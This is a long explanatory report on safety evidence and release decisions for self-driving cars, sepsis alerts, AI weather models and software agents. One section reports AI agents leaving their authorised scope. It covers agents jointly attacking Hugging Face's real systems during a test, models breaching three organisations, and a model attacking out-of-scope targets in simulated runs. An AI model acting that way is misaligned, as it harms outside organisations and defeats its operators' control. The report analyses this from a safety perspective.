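| What the researchers counted | AUC | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient once, by the highest score | 0.86 | 6 |
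| Each prediction, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours | 0.62 | 24 |

The second row is closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time. These hospitals used the model without local tuning, which may have lowered both results.

Many hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff receive fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm can mute a later alert that the patient needs. Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off in Tempe when they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

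None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they say the question needs further research.

### Oversight of medical software that changes

An update can improve a medical program or introduce a new fault, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide which updates to review. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can seek approval for planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device, describing each change, how the company will develop and test it, and the expected effect. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that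 some modifications still require a new application.

This is a compromise between gathering all the evidence again for every version and trusting every update. A similar rule for cars would have required Waymo to describe in advance how it would test changes to the software that predicts other road users' intentions. Those tests might have exposed the school bus fault introduced in August 2025, but only if they included a car waiting for a school bus.

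The plans apply only to software that counts as a medical device. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on programs that advise clinicians. According to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026), the agency removed a statement that a program is a device if it supports time-critical decisions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns against inferring much from the removal, because the guidance still includes time-critical programs in its examples of devices. A summary by CITI Program, which provides research training, lists sepsis alerts among those examples.

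Programs that generate text are harder to assess because a user can type anything. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency suggests judging risk by what the device does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. It is exploring an assessment modelled on the training of doctors, with general tests of knowledge and safety followed by evidence from realistic clinical use. That evidence could come from a silent trial like the one in Massachusetts.

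The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This resembles the case for releasing self-driving cars early, and the approach depends on whether monitoring can detect harm. The sepsis studies give some reason for caution, because researchers got very different results from the same model when they changed the definition of sepsis or the unit they counted. The discussion paper is not policy, and comments closed on 19 October.

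### Cyclones removed from the training data

Testing how a machine handles an unprecedented event is hard because researchers would have to wait for one to happen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on five versions of the historical record for 1979 to 2015.

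| Samples removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all the strong cyclones | About as good |
| Those with a Category 3 to 5 cyclone anywhere, also about a quarter | Far too weak |
| Those with a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Those with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

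The random removal hardly affected the forecasts, so the failure in the third row must come from the missing storms and not from having less data. The researchers trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

One test case was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 mph in a day. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, and the researchers counted anything below 970 hectopascals (hPa) as Category 5. With the full training data, almost all of the 255 forecasts reached that level. The training data without strong cyclones included nothing below 988 hPa in the tropics, and all the forecasts from models trained on it stayed above 980 hPa. They showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. Such false reassurance could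 lead officials to call off an evacuation.

A check for unfamiliar input would have caught only some of these failures. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. A check could have flagged the unusual pressure. But the model also failed when the forecast started a day before the storm became unusual. The input was then an ordinary storm, and the model's predictions stayed close to the range in the training data, so a check would have had little to detect.

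Average scores did not reveal the problem either, so a forecaster who compared only those scores could have chosen a flawed model. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the strongest storms about as well.

Training on storms from other regions helped the model forecast strong storms in the Western Pacific. Even without strong Western Pacific storms in its training data, it could forecast many storms there reaching Category 5, and it matched the fully trained model on 3 of the 13 it was tested on. Its remaining weakness may come from having fewer examples, since the Western Pacific supplied about half of the strong storms.

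Training on storms outside the tropics did not help, although many of them had equally low pressure. Sun and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of storm work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses, whereas storms at higher latitudes depend on temperature differences between air masses. Similarly, cities that are alike by Jang's measure could differ in what causes a self-driving car to make mistakes.

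Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of weather. They expect other models to share its weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they have not shown this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that those in operational use improved forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over a leading physics-based system was larger near cyclones than worldwide. This is good evidence for using them on storms like those in the record. It does not contradict the earlier result, because the newer models' training data included strong cyclones.

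One possible remedy is to simulate the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026), small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona turned it into a storm that struck the US East Coast on a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Forecasters could train on such storms, but simulated storms, like simulated traffic, are only as realistic as the model that produced them.

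A driving company could copy the cyclone experiment by removing every construction zone from its training data and then testing the software on recorded construction zones in simulation. That would show how the software handles one condition absent from its training. The company would have to repeat the test with other conditions, because the cyclone model's success depended on which storms were in its training data. Training would also take a lot of computing. Each of the 25 weather models took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

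### Software agents outside their authorised scope

A software agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks on computer systems, such as writing and running code. Its authorised scope is the set of systems and actions its user has approved, and it serves much the same purpose as a car's operational design domain. However, a car may still drive safely outside its domain, whereas an agent that leaves its scope has already done something its user did not approve.

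In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI described the attack in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, the attack is closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones. Similarly, the seven Waymos that entered construction zones on the same day are closer to one failure than to seven.

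Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As with Uber's test car in Tempe, the testing itself put outsiders at risk. A developer therefore needs to assess the safety of both the test and the product.

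Researchers can sometimes use simulations to safely measure how often an agent exceeds its scope. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, so these rates are not estimates for the public version, but they suggest that a more capable model can be worse at staying within its scope.

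OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Comparing the fields

| | Is there a benchmark? | Is exposure counted? | Is harm reversible? | Can use be confined to tested conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
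| Self-driving cars | Human crash rates | Miles, if the company publishes them | Injuries often are not | Partly, by road, speed and weather |
| Sepsis alerts | Doctors' own recognition of sepsis | Yes, in patients or predictions | A false alert usually is, but a missed case may not be | Partly, by hospital and ward |
| Cyclone forecasts | Physics-based models and the storm itself | Yes, but extreme storms are few | A forecast is, until it is too late to evacuate | No, because nobody chooses the weather |
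| Software agents | No established one | In test runs, but less clearly in use | Deleted files may be, but leaked data are not | Partly, by limiting access |

The positive risk balance criterion is easiest to apply when a machine replaces a human, as a driverless taxi does. A sepsis alert assists a doctor, so a hospital should compare doctors who receive alerts with doctors who do not. A model that is less accurate than a doctor can still help if it catches cases the doctor misses, but even an accurate model is useless if it flags only patients whom doctors are already treating. For software agents, a company would need to know how often human staff with the same access exceed their authority, and no standard figure exists.

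The rule of three applies in all four fields, but the number of relevant cases varies widely. Michigan had 2,552 sepsis cases in less than a year, enough to estimate the share missed to within about two percentage points. Sun and colleagues had 20 Category 5 cyclones from six years, so a model that forecast all 20 correctly could still fail on about 14% of such storms. A developer can test an agent on thousands of simulated tasks, but a result with no failures would apply only to similar tasks.

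The time available to correct a mistake also differs. A nurse can examine a patient before acting on an alert, and forecasters can issue a new forecast every few hours, whereas the car in Tempe had 5.6 seconds. Human backup is therefore more practical in hospitals and weather offices than in a car, provided that false alarms do not exhaust the people who check them. A missed case or a wrongly reassuring forecast is more dangerous than a false alarm because it gives nobody a reason to look again. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in deaths.

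Restrictions on use transfer less well from self-driving cars to these fields. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, while a weather service cannot decline to forecast a record storm. But it can run a physics-based model alongside the learned one and treat a large difference between their forecasts as a warning. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert, as Michigan did, if its doctors can still recognise sepsis without it. A company can limit an agent's access to other systems, but the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic show that it also has to check that the limits work.

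## Limiting exposure and making the release decision

A car company can limit the harm its cars do in untested conditions without first improving how they drive. It can keep them away from places where they may fail, have them stop or request help when their software is uncertain how to proceed, and give new software to a few cars first. These safeguards sometimes fail too, and anyone deciding whether to release a car has to allow for those failures.

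### Keeping cars out of a condition

In California, a company that wants to deploy automated cars must certify that it has designed them so that they cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of rules adopted in April 2026, also requires the company to explain how the cars identify weather that should make them stop.

A restriction works only when the car has the information that triggers it. Companies can reliably exclude a type of road, a speed or a time of day, because the car always has that information. Conditions that appear without notice are harder to exclude. If a map lists 90% of work zones, the cars will still meet the other 10%, and those may be the hardest to handle if a crew set them up in a hurry with few signs. Waymo's flood restrictions had this weakness, since two cars stopped in floodwater a month after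 the restrictions took effect.

A company can also limit how far its cars drive. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company sets a maximum mileage for its fleet and divides it among cities. Two cities may have the same rainfall limit, but Waymo can allow fewer miles in the one with more rain or less predictable weather. A mileage cap reduces how often a fault injures people, although it doesn't make each mile safer. If a fault injures one person every million miles on average, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will injure about four people a week, while one driving 100,000 miles a week will injure about one person every ten weeks.

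Local emergency officials in California can now impose a restriction themselves by sending a company an electronic message that marks an area to avoid. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. This should help at a fire or crime scene, but somebody has to notice the danger first, and a car already stuck in floodwater can't leave.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A car can avoid a work zone that is missing from its map only if it detects something unusual. Engineers can add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each scene looks and program the car to respond when the score passes a threshold.

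The simplest detector uses the driving model's confidence in its top label. If that confidence is 99%, the detector classes the scene as familiar, and if it is 40%, as unfamiliar. This method takes little computation, but it fails when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

Another method measures distance. A neural network turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, and similar images usually produce similar lists. Engineers calculate the average list for the training images, $\mu$, and a matrix, $\Sigma$, that describes how the numbers normally vary together. The unfamiliarity score is the distance from the average, measured in units of normal variation:

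$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu)}$$

This method fails if the network never learned to represent the difference that matters. For example, if deep water and wet asphalt produce nearly the same list of numbers, the method will classify deep water as familiar.

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. However, networks trained on the same data can all fail in the same way. All five weather models trained on data without strong cyclones forecast Hurricane Lee to be much weaker than it was, so comparing them would have given little warning.

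Most published error rates come from collections of photographs rather than roads. In the experiments that introduced ODIN, a 2017 detector, a network trained to sort small photographs into ten categories received photographs of mostly different things. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the simple confidence method missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and ODIN missed 4.3%. Dangerous road scenes may be harder to detect because they can differ from safe ones only in a small detail, such as the depth of a puddle.

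Rejecting 5% of familiar scenes would also make a car almost unusable. In an invented example, one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width with centres three standard deviations apart.

| Familiar scenes wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar scenes missed | False alarms per million scenes | Real alarms per million scenes |
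|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 50,000 | 91 |
| 1% | 25% | 10,000 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 1,000 | 46 |
| 0.01% | 76% | 100 | 24 |

Most alarms are false in every row because unfamiliar scenes are rare. A company that wants few false alarms must accept that the detector will miss most unfamiliar scenes.

The trade-off is easier if the car's first response is mild. Slowing down a little after a false alarm delays the trip by a few seconds, so engineers can set a sensitive threshold for slowing and a stricter one for stopping. Waymo's June 2026 update similarly made its cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Engineers can also require several alarms in a row, which filters out errors from a single bad image but takes time the car may need for braking.

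### Stopping, and when it is dangerous

A car that cannot continue is supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere safe. California requires companies to describe how a car would do this after a system failure, including how it would move a safe distance from active traffic lanes, as far as practicable, and how it would keep driving until it reached a suitable place to stop.

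Whether the car should stop at once after an alarm depends on where it is. Suppose the detector in the example flags 1% of familiar scenes, so about 0.74% of its alarms are real. If driving on through a truly unfamiliar scene causes a crash one time in 20, driving on after an alarm causes one about once in 2,700 alarms. If stopping on a quiet street leads to a crash once in 100,000 stops, the car should stop there. But if stopping in a freeway lane leads to a crash once in 1,000 stops, the car should slow down and continue to the shoulder or the next exit.

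A stricter detector can reverse the second answer. If it flags only 0.1% of familiar scenes, about 4.4% of its alarms are real, and driving on has about a 1 in 450 chance of causing a crash. Stopping is then safer even in the freeway lane. (The calculation treats all crashes as equally severe and ignores other harm, such as delaying an ambulance.)

A fallback can also be dangerous because the car's software has assessed the situation incorrectly, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback in the situations that trigger it. For instance, a car that is stopping because a camera has failed has to find the shoulder without that camera.

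Waymo considers stopped cars when it reviews a release. Favarò and colleagues call the event a stop if the car can recover and a stranding if someone has to retrieve it. Reviewers compare the predicted rates of both with targets, which Waymo has not published. They pay attention to roads near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles and the estimated contribution to crashes, so the review covers harm that a crash rate can miss.

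### Remote workers as a safeguard

California's new rules require a special permit for workers who drive a car remotely, but only a driver's licence for remote assistants, who just give advice, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Bad advice from a remote assistant can still cause a serious failure. In Austin, an assistant wrongly told a Waymo that it had not encountered a loading school bus. A company could require two workers to agree before a car abandons a cautious choice. If each worker gave a wrong answer once in 200 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both workers would see the same unclear image and could make the same mistake. Every question would also take twice as much work.

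The number of workers also limits how many cars can operate safely. On average, the number of busy workers is

$$\text{busy workers} = \text{requests per minute} \times \text{minutes per request}$$

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute. About 17 workers are busy on average, so 25 can usually answer quickly. If a power cut makes every car request help every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 workers, and the original 25 could support only 125 cars.

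The company can hire more workers, give its cars a way to proceed without help, or withdraw most of them before a queue forms. It has to estimate the size of the surge before expanding the fleet, because average waiting times on normal days will look fine even if a surge would cause long delays.

California requires companies to use a redundant communications network and to explain what their cars do if the link fails. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let those officials move a car or have it moved. The 30-second deadline does not apply to requests from the cars.

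### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit exposure by starting with very few cars or very easy conditions and expanding only if the results are good. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) gives a detailed example from UNICARagil, a German research project that built four driverless prototypes.

| Stage | What the project could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Drive manually on test sites at up to about 5 km/h |
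| 2 | Drive manually on test sites without that limit |
| 3 | Test automated functions in a controlled environment, with safety drivers |
| 4 | Rehearse the demonstration without guests |
| 5 | Demonstrate the vehicles to the public on a test track |

The team agreed early on what evidence each stage would require. Before a stage could begin, developers documented the limits of their components, safety engineers checked that tests had covered the safety requirements, and an outside certification agency gave a recommendation. A committee then decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The demonstration took place in May 2023, with passengers in three of the vehicles. The team never ran the vehicles in open traffic, but its process shows how developers can require specific evidence before each increase in exposure.

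Waymo releases new software gradually across its fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at first to check that the cars perform as predicted. Favarò and colleagues write that each rollout follows a plan set in advance, but they do not say how many crashes or near misses would stop it.

A stopping rule has to balance the risk of pausing a safe release against the risk of continuing an unsafe one. Suppose a company predicts that a new version will have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers, and lets it drive 2 million miles before expanding the release. The table shows how often three possible rules would pause the release.

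| Pause after this many injury crashes | Chance of pausing a version that performs as predicted | Chance of pausing a version as dangerous as human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 88% |
| 7 | 0.06% | 64% |

Before the first crash, the company should decide how many injuries would halt the release. Afterwards, people who want the release to continue can argue that one crash was the other driver's fault and another was a freak event. For a rare condition, the company can't wait for several injuries, but it could pause freeway driving the first time a car enters a closed work zone.

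A small first stage reduces the number of incidents that happen while engineers fix a fault, but not always the number that happen before they recognise it. If a fault causes one incident per million miles and takes two weeks to fix, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week will have, on average, eight more incidents in that time, and one driving 400,000 miles a week will have 0.8. But if engineers need three incidents to see the pattern, a small fleet will also have three, over a longer period.

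### Safety cases and UL 4600

A company has to bring this evidence together before anyone can judge it. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a company's formal explanation, with evidence, of how it determined that its system is safe enough to operate without a human driver.

The argument in a safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into claims that reviewers can check. A hypothetical safety case for freeway driving might claim that the car recognises work zones, slows down if it is unsure, and can stop outside the traffic lanes. Track tests with different cone layouts could support the first of these claims. Reviewers then look for reasons the evidence might not support it, such as a test set with no work zones at night.

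UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Koopman led its original drafting. The standard contains long lists of topics, and a company must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment and monitoring after release, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. The lists make it harder to forget a known kind of hazard, but a well-written safety case can still rest on a bad estimate.

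At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. That should catch some wishful thinking, but they all work for a company that wants to expand.

### Waymo's acceptance criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (Favarò et al., 2025) notes that the industry has no consensus on how to decide when a system is ready. Waymo's own method uses twelve criteria, which the paper also proposes for other companies.

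| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Predicted driving | Avoiding collisions; predicted collision rate; improper stops and strandings; obeying traffic rules |
| Serious harm | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists; severe crash scenarios |
| Finding and managing problems | Worst plausible severity of each bug; unresolved risks; monitoring on the road |

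In the collision avoidance tests, engineers simulate another road user creating a dangerous situation and compare the car's result with a reference driver's. Waymo has used a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, a stricter standard than the average human driver. Engineers predict the collision rate by combining real events with simulations of what would have happened in near misses, then compare it with human crash rates.

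The criterion on severe crashes deals most directly with untested conditions. Engineers assess whether they have covered the foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and track how quickly they discover new ones. A falling discovery rate is encouraging, but the rate may also fall because the fleet keeps driving the same streets.

Each method has an owner, who reports to a committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation to a Safety Board, which approves the release and decides how many miles to allow and where. Waymo combines the twelve results by judgement rather than with a formula, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a release, and Waymo reports that this has happened.

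Waymo leaves out its numerical targets because it thinks the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. That is reasonable for a shared standard, but outsiders cannot check the company's own decisions without the targets. Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers six months after publishing the criteria, and its cars later drove into closed work zones. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published criteria whether the review missed this risk or judged it acceptable.

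### Who gives permission

US federal regulators do not approve automated driving systems before release. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, few of which concern driving decisions. NHTSA encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments but does not approve or comment on them, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The agency's main power is to investigate defects and require recalls after release.

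California requires a company to get permission before deploying self-driving cars commercially. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must test its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Expanding the conditions on an existing permit generally requires another 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks.

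These distances are much too short to demonstrate safety. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles after 50,000 miles without one, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The mileage can reveal a car that is obviously not ready, but the DMV has to base most of its decision on the safety case.

The DMV itself evaluates the safety case and may consult outside experts. Before the rules took effect, some commenters objected that the rules demanded more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection. To approve a deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Leaving the term undefined lets the DMV respond to hazards that nobody listed, but a company cannot know in advance exactly what it has to prove.

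The DMV can also revoke a permit or restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or the places and weather it can drive in. It used a power of this kind when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours. The Teamsters union has promised to challenge the rules in court, and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

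European governments approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers Level 4 systems, and UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. But neither regulation defines risk itself, so manufacturers and authorities may disagree about what a company has to measure.

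In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. They are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which belong to separate international agreements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to UN News (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers also need a safety management system, a safety case, evidence from simulations and from track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

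A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. UN News gave a date about a month after adoption, but January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185 because countries have six months to object. Under the procedures in United Nations (2026), the regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply it.

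Countries in the older of the two agreements recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a car in all of them with one approval. The United States, Canada and China supported the same technical rules under the other agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. Recognition saves repeated testing, but it also requires authorities to watch for conditions that were rare where the car was tested, such as snow. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

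Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow some pilots earlier.

| Place | Before release | After release | Status in late 2026 |
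|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Investigations and recalls | In force |
| California | Staged testing, a safety case and a permit | Restrictions, suspension or revocation | Adopted in April 2026, with some provisions phased in |
| European Union | Approval of the vehicle type | Monitoring, and withdrawal of approval | In force since 2022 |
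| Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval, including an audit of safety management | Continuous monitoring | Expected in force in January 2027 |
| Britain | Authorisation by the government | Suspension or withdrawal of authorisation | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |

### Approval before release, or correction afterwards

The argument for requiring approval is that it can stop a dangerous car before anyone gets hurt. Like testing, it works best for known hazards. For unforeseen hazards, approval depends on whether the company searched carefully for them and limited exposure.

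Correcting faults after deployment lets the regulator use evidence from real roads, but the public bears the risk while the regulator collects it. The faulty software that made Waymo's cars pass school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in that time. Recalls also depend on the repair fixing the fault, and Waymo's cars had further failures after each of its three recalls.

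Requiring approval for changes can delay repairs as well as new dangers. Covington notes that California requires a modified permit for certain changes to a car's operation, with more testing and paperwork. Nolte and colleagues raise a similar concern about Europe, where regulators have to write suitable rules before a company can sell the technology. A sensible system would let a company restrict its cars' operation immediately but require approval to expand it, because a mistaken restriction is usually much less dangerous than a mistaken expansion.

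The freeway incidents support giving regulators the power both to approve deployment and to end exposure afterwards. Waymo held a California permit, so approval did not prevent the incidents, but the DMV could end the exposure within a week of the November ones.

### An invented release decision

The following example applies these ideas to a company that wants to start driverless freeway service. All the numbers are invented and are in injury crashes per 10 million freeway miles.

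Human drivers have 4 crashes. The automated car has 1 if it handles work zones properly and 9 if it does not. After simulation and track tests, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the car handles work zones properly.

The company could hold the car back, release it on all freeway miles, or release it with a restriction that leaves the 20% of miles near mapped work zones to human drivers. With the restriction, the car has 0.8 crashes on its 80% of the miles, and human drivers have another 0.8 on the rest. The total is 1.6 if the car can handle work zones. If it can't, an unrestricted release would add 8 crashes. The restriction prevents 90% of these, and the remaining 0.8, which happen at work zones missing from the map, bring the total to 2.4.

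| Option | Car handles work zones | Car does not | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Full release | 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Restricted release | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.76 |

A company that compared only full release and holding back would choose full release, because its expected total is lower. Restricted release is better than both. It beats holding back whether or not the car handles work zones, so the company can make that choice without knowing how likely the car is to handle them.

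If $p$ is the chance that the car handles work zones, full release is better than restricted release when

$$p + 9(1-p) < 1.6p + 2.4(1-p)$$

which is true if $p$ is above about 92%. At 80%, the company should restrict the car even though it will probably turn out to be safe everywhere.

The company could also wait until it knows whether the car can handle work zones. It would then choose full release if the car can and restricted release if it can't, for an expected total of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2.4 = 1.28$ crashes per 10 million miles. That is 0.48 fewer than with restricted release now. But during the wait, people drive themselves and have 4 crashes per 10 million miles instead of 1.76, which is 2.24 more. Waiting would reduce total crashes only if the company could use the answer for more than 4.7 times as many miles as people drove during the wait, and had no way to learn it during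 restricted use.

The company can usually gather more evidence before it sends driverless cars into work zones. Test drivers can supervise the car there while the driverless fleet avoids them, and engineers can run the software in the background while a human drives and compare its plans with what the human did. Suppose a car that can handle work zones never fails in them, while one that cannot handle them fails in one of every 50. If the company starts out 80% confident that its car can handle them, about 50 supervised passes without a failure would raise that confidence to 92%. If the bad car fails only once in 1,000, the same increase would take about 1,000 passes. The work zones would have to vary enough for each pass to count as a separate test.

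### What would change the decision

Some changes to the assumptions make full release better on average, and one makes it better to wait.

| Assumption | Hold back | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| The car has a 95% chance of handling work zones | 4 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| The restriction removes only 30% of the added crashes | 4 | 2.6 | 2.72 |
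| Humans crash three times as often near work zones as elsewhere | 4 | 2.6 | 2.67 |
| Each added work-zone crash counts as three | 4 | 5.8 | 2.08 |
| An unforeseen condition adds 3 expected crashes under full release | 4 | 5.6 | 4.16 |

The benefit of restricted release depends on the quality of the map. Restricted release has fewer expected crashes than full release if it removes more than 37.5% of the added crashes. It has to remove at least 70% of them to be no worse than human drivers even if the car cannot handle work zones. A company should therefore measure how many work zones its map misses before relying on the restriction.

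Human drivers may also do badly near work zones, which would make handing those miles to them less useful. The handover itself can cause crashes, and restricted release loses its advantage over full release if handovers add more than 0.84 crashes. In the row where humans crash three times as often near work zones, full release averages only 0.07 fewer crashes than restricted release, but its worst result is 9 crashes, compared with 3.3 under the restriction. A cautious regulator could reasonably give up that small average gain to avoid the risk of 9 crashes.

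Crash severity, by contrast, counts against full release. If crashes at work zones tend to injure workers on foot, counting each added crash as three to reflect that harm makes full release worse than holding back. A regulator who insists that no group face more risk would also have to find out how many of the remaining 0.8 added crashes involve road workers, since the restricted option could still put those workers at greater risk.

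The scenario in the last row is the hardest to rule out. It assumes a 10% chance that some condition nobody has listed adds 30 crashes per 10 million automated miles. Restricted release then has a slightly higher expected total than holding back, because avoiding work zones doesn't reduce the danger from the unlisted condition. The company can't reliably estimate the probability of such a condition, but it can limit the harm by starting with, say, 200,000 miles. If the condition exists, it will cause 0.6 injury crashes on average during that stage. It has a 55% chance of causing none, so the stopping rule has to include near misses.
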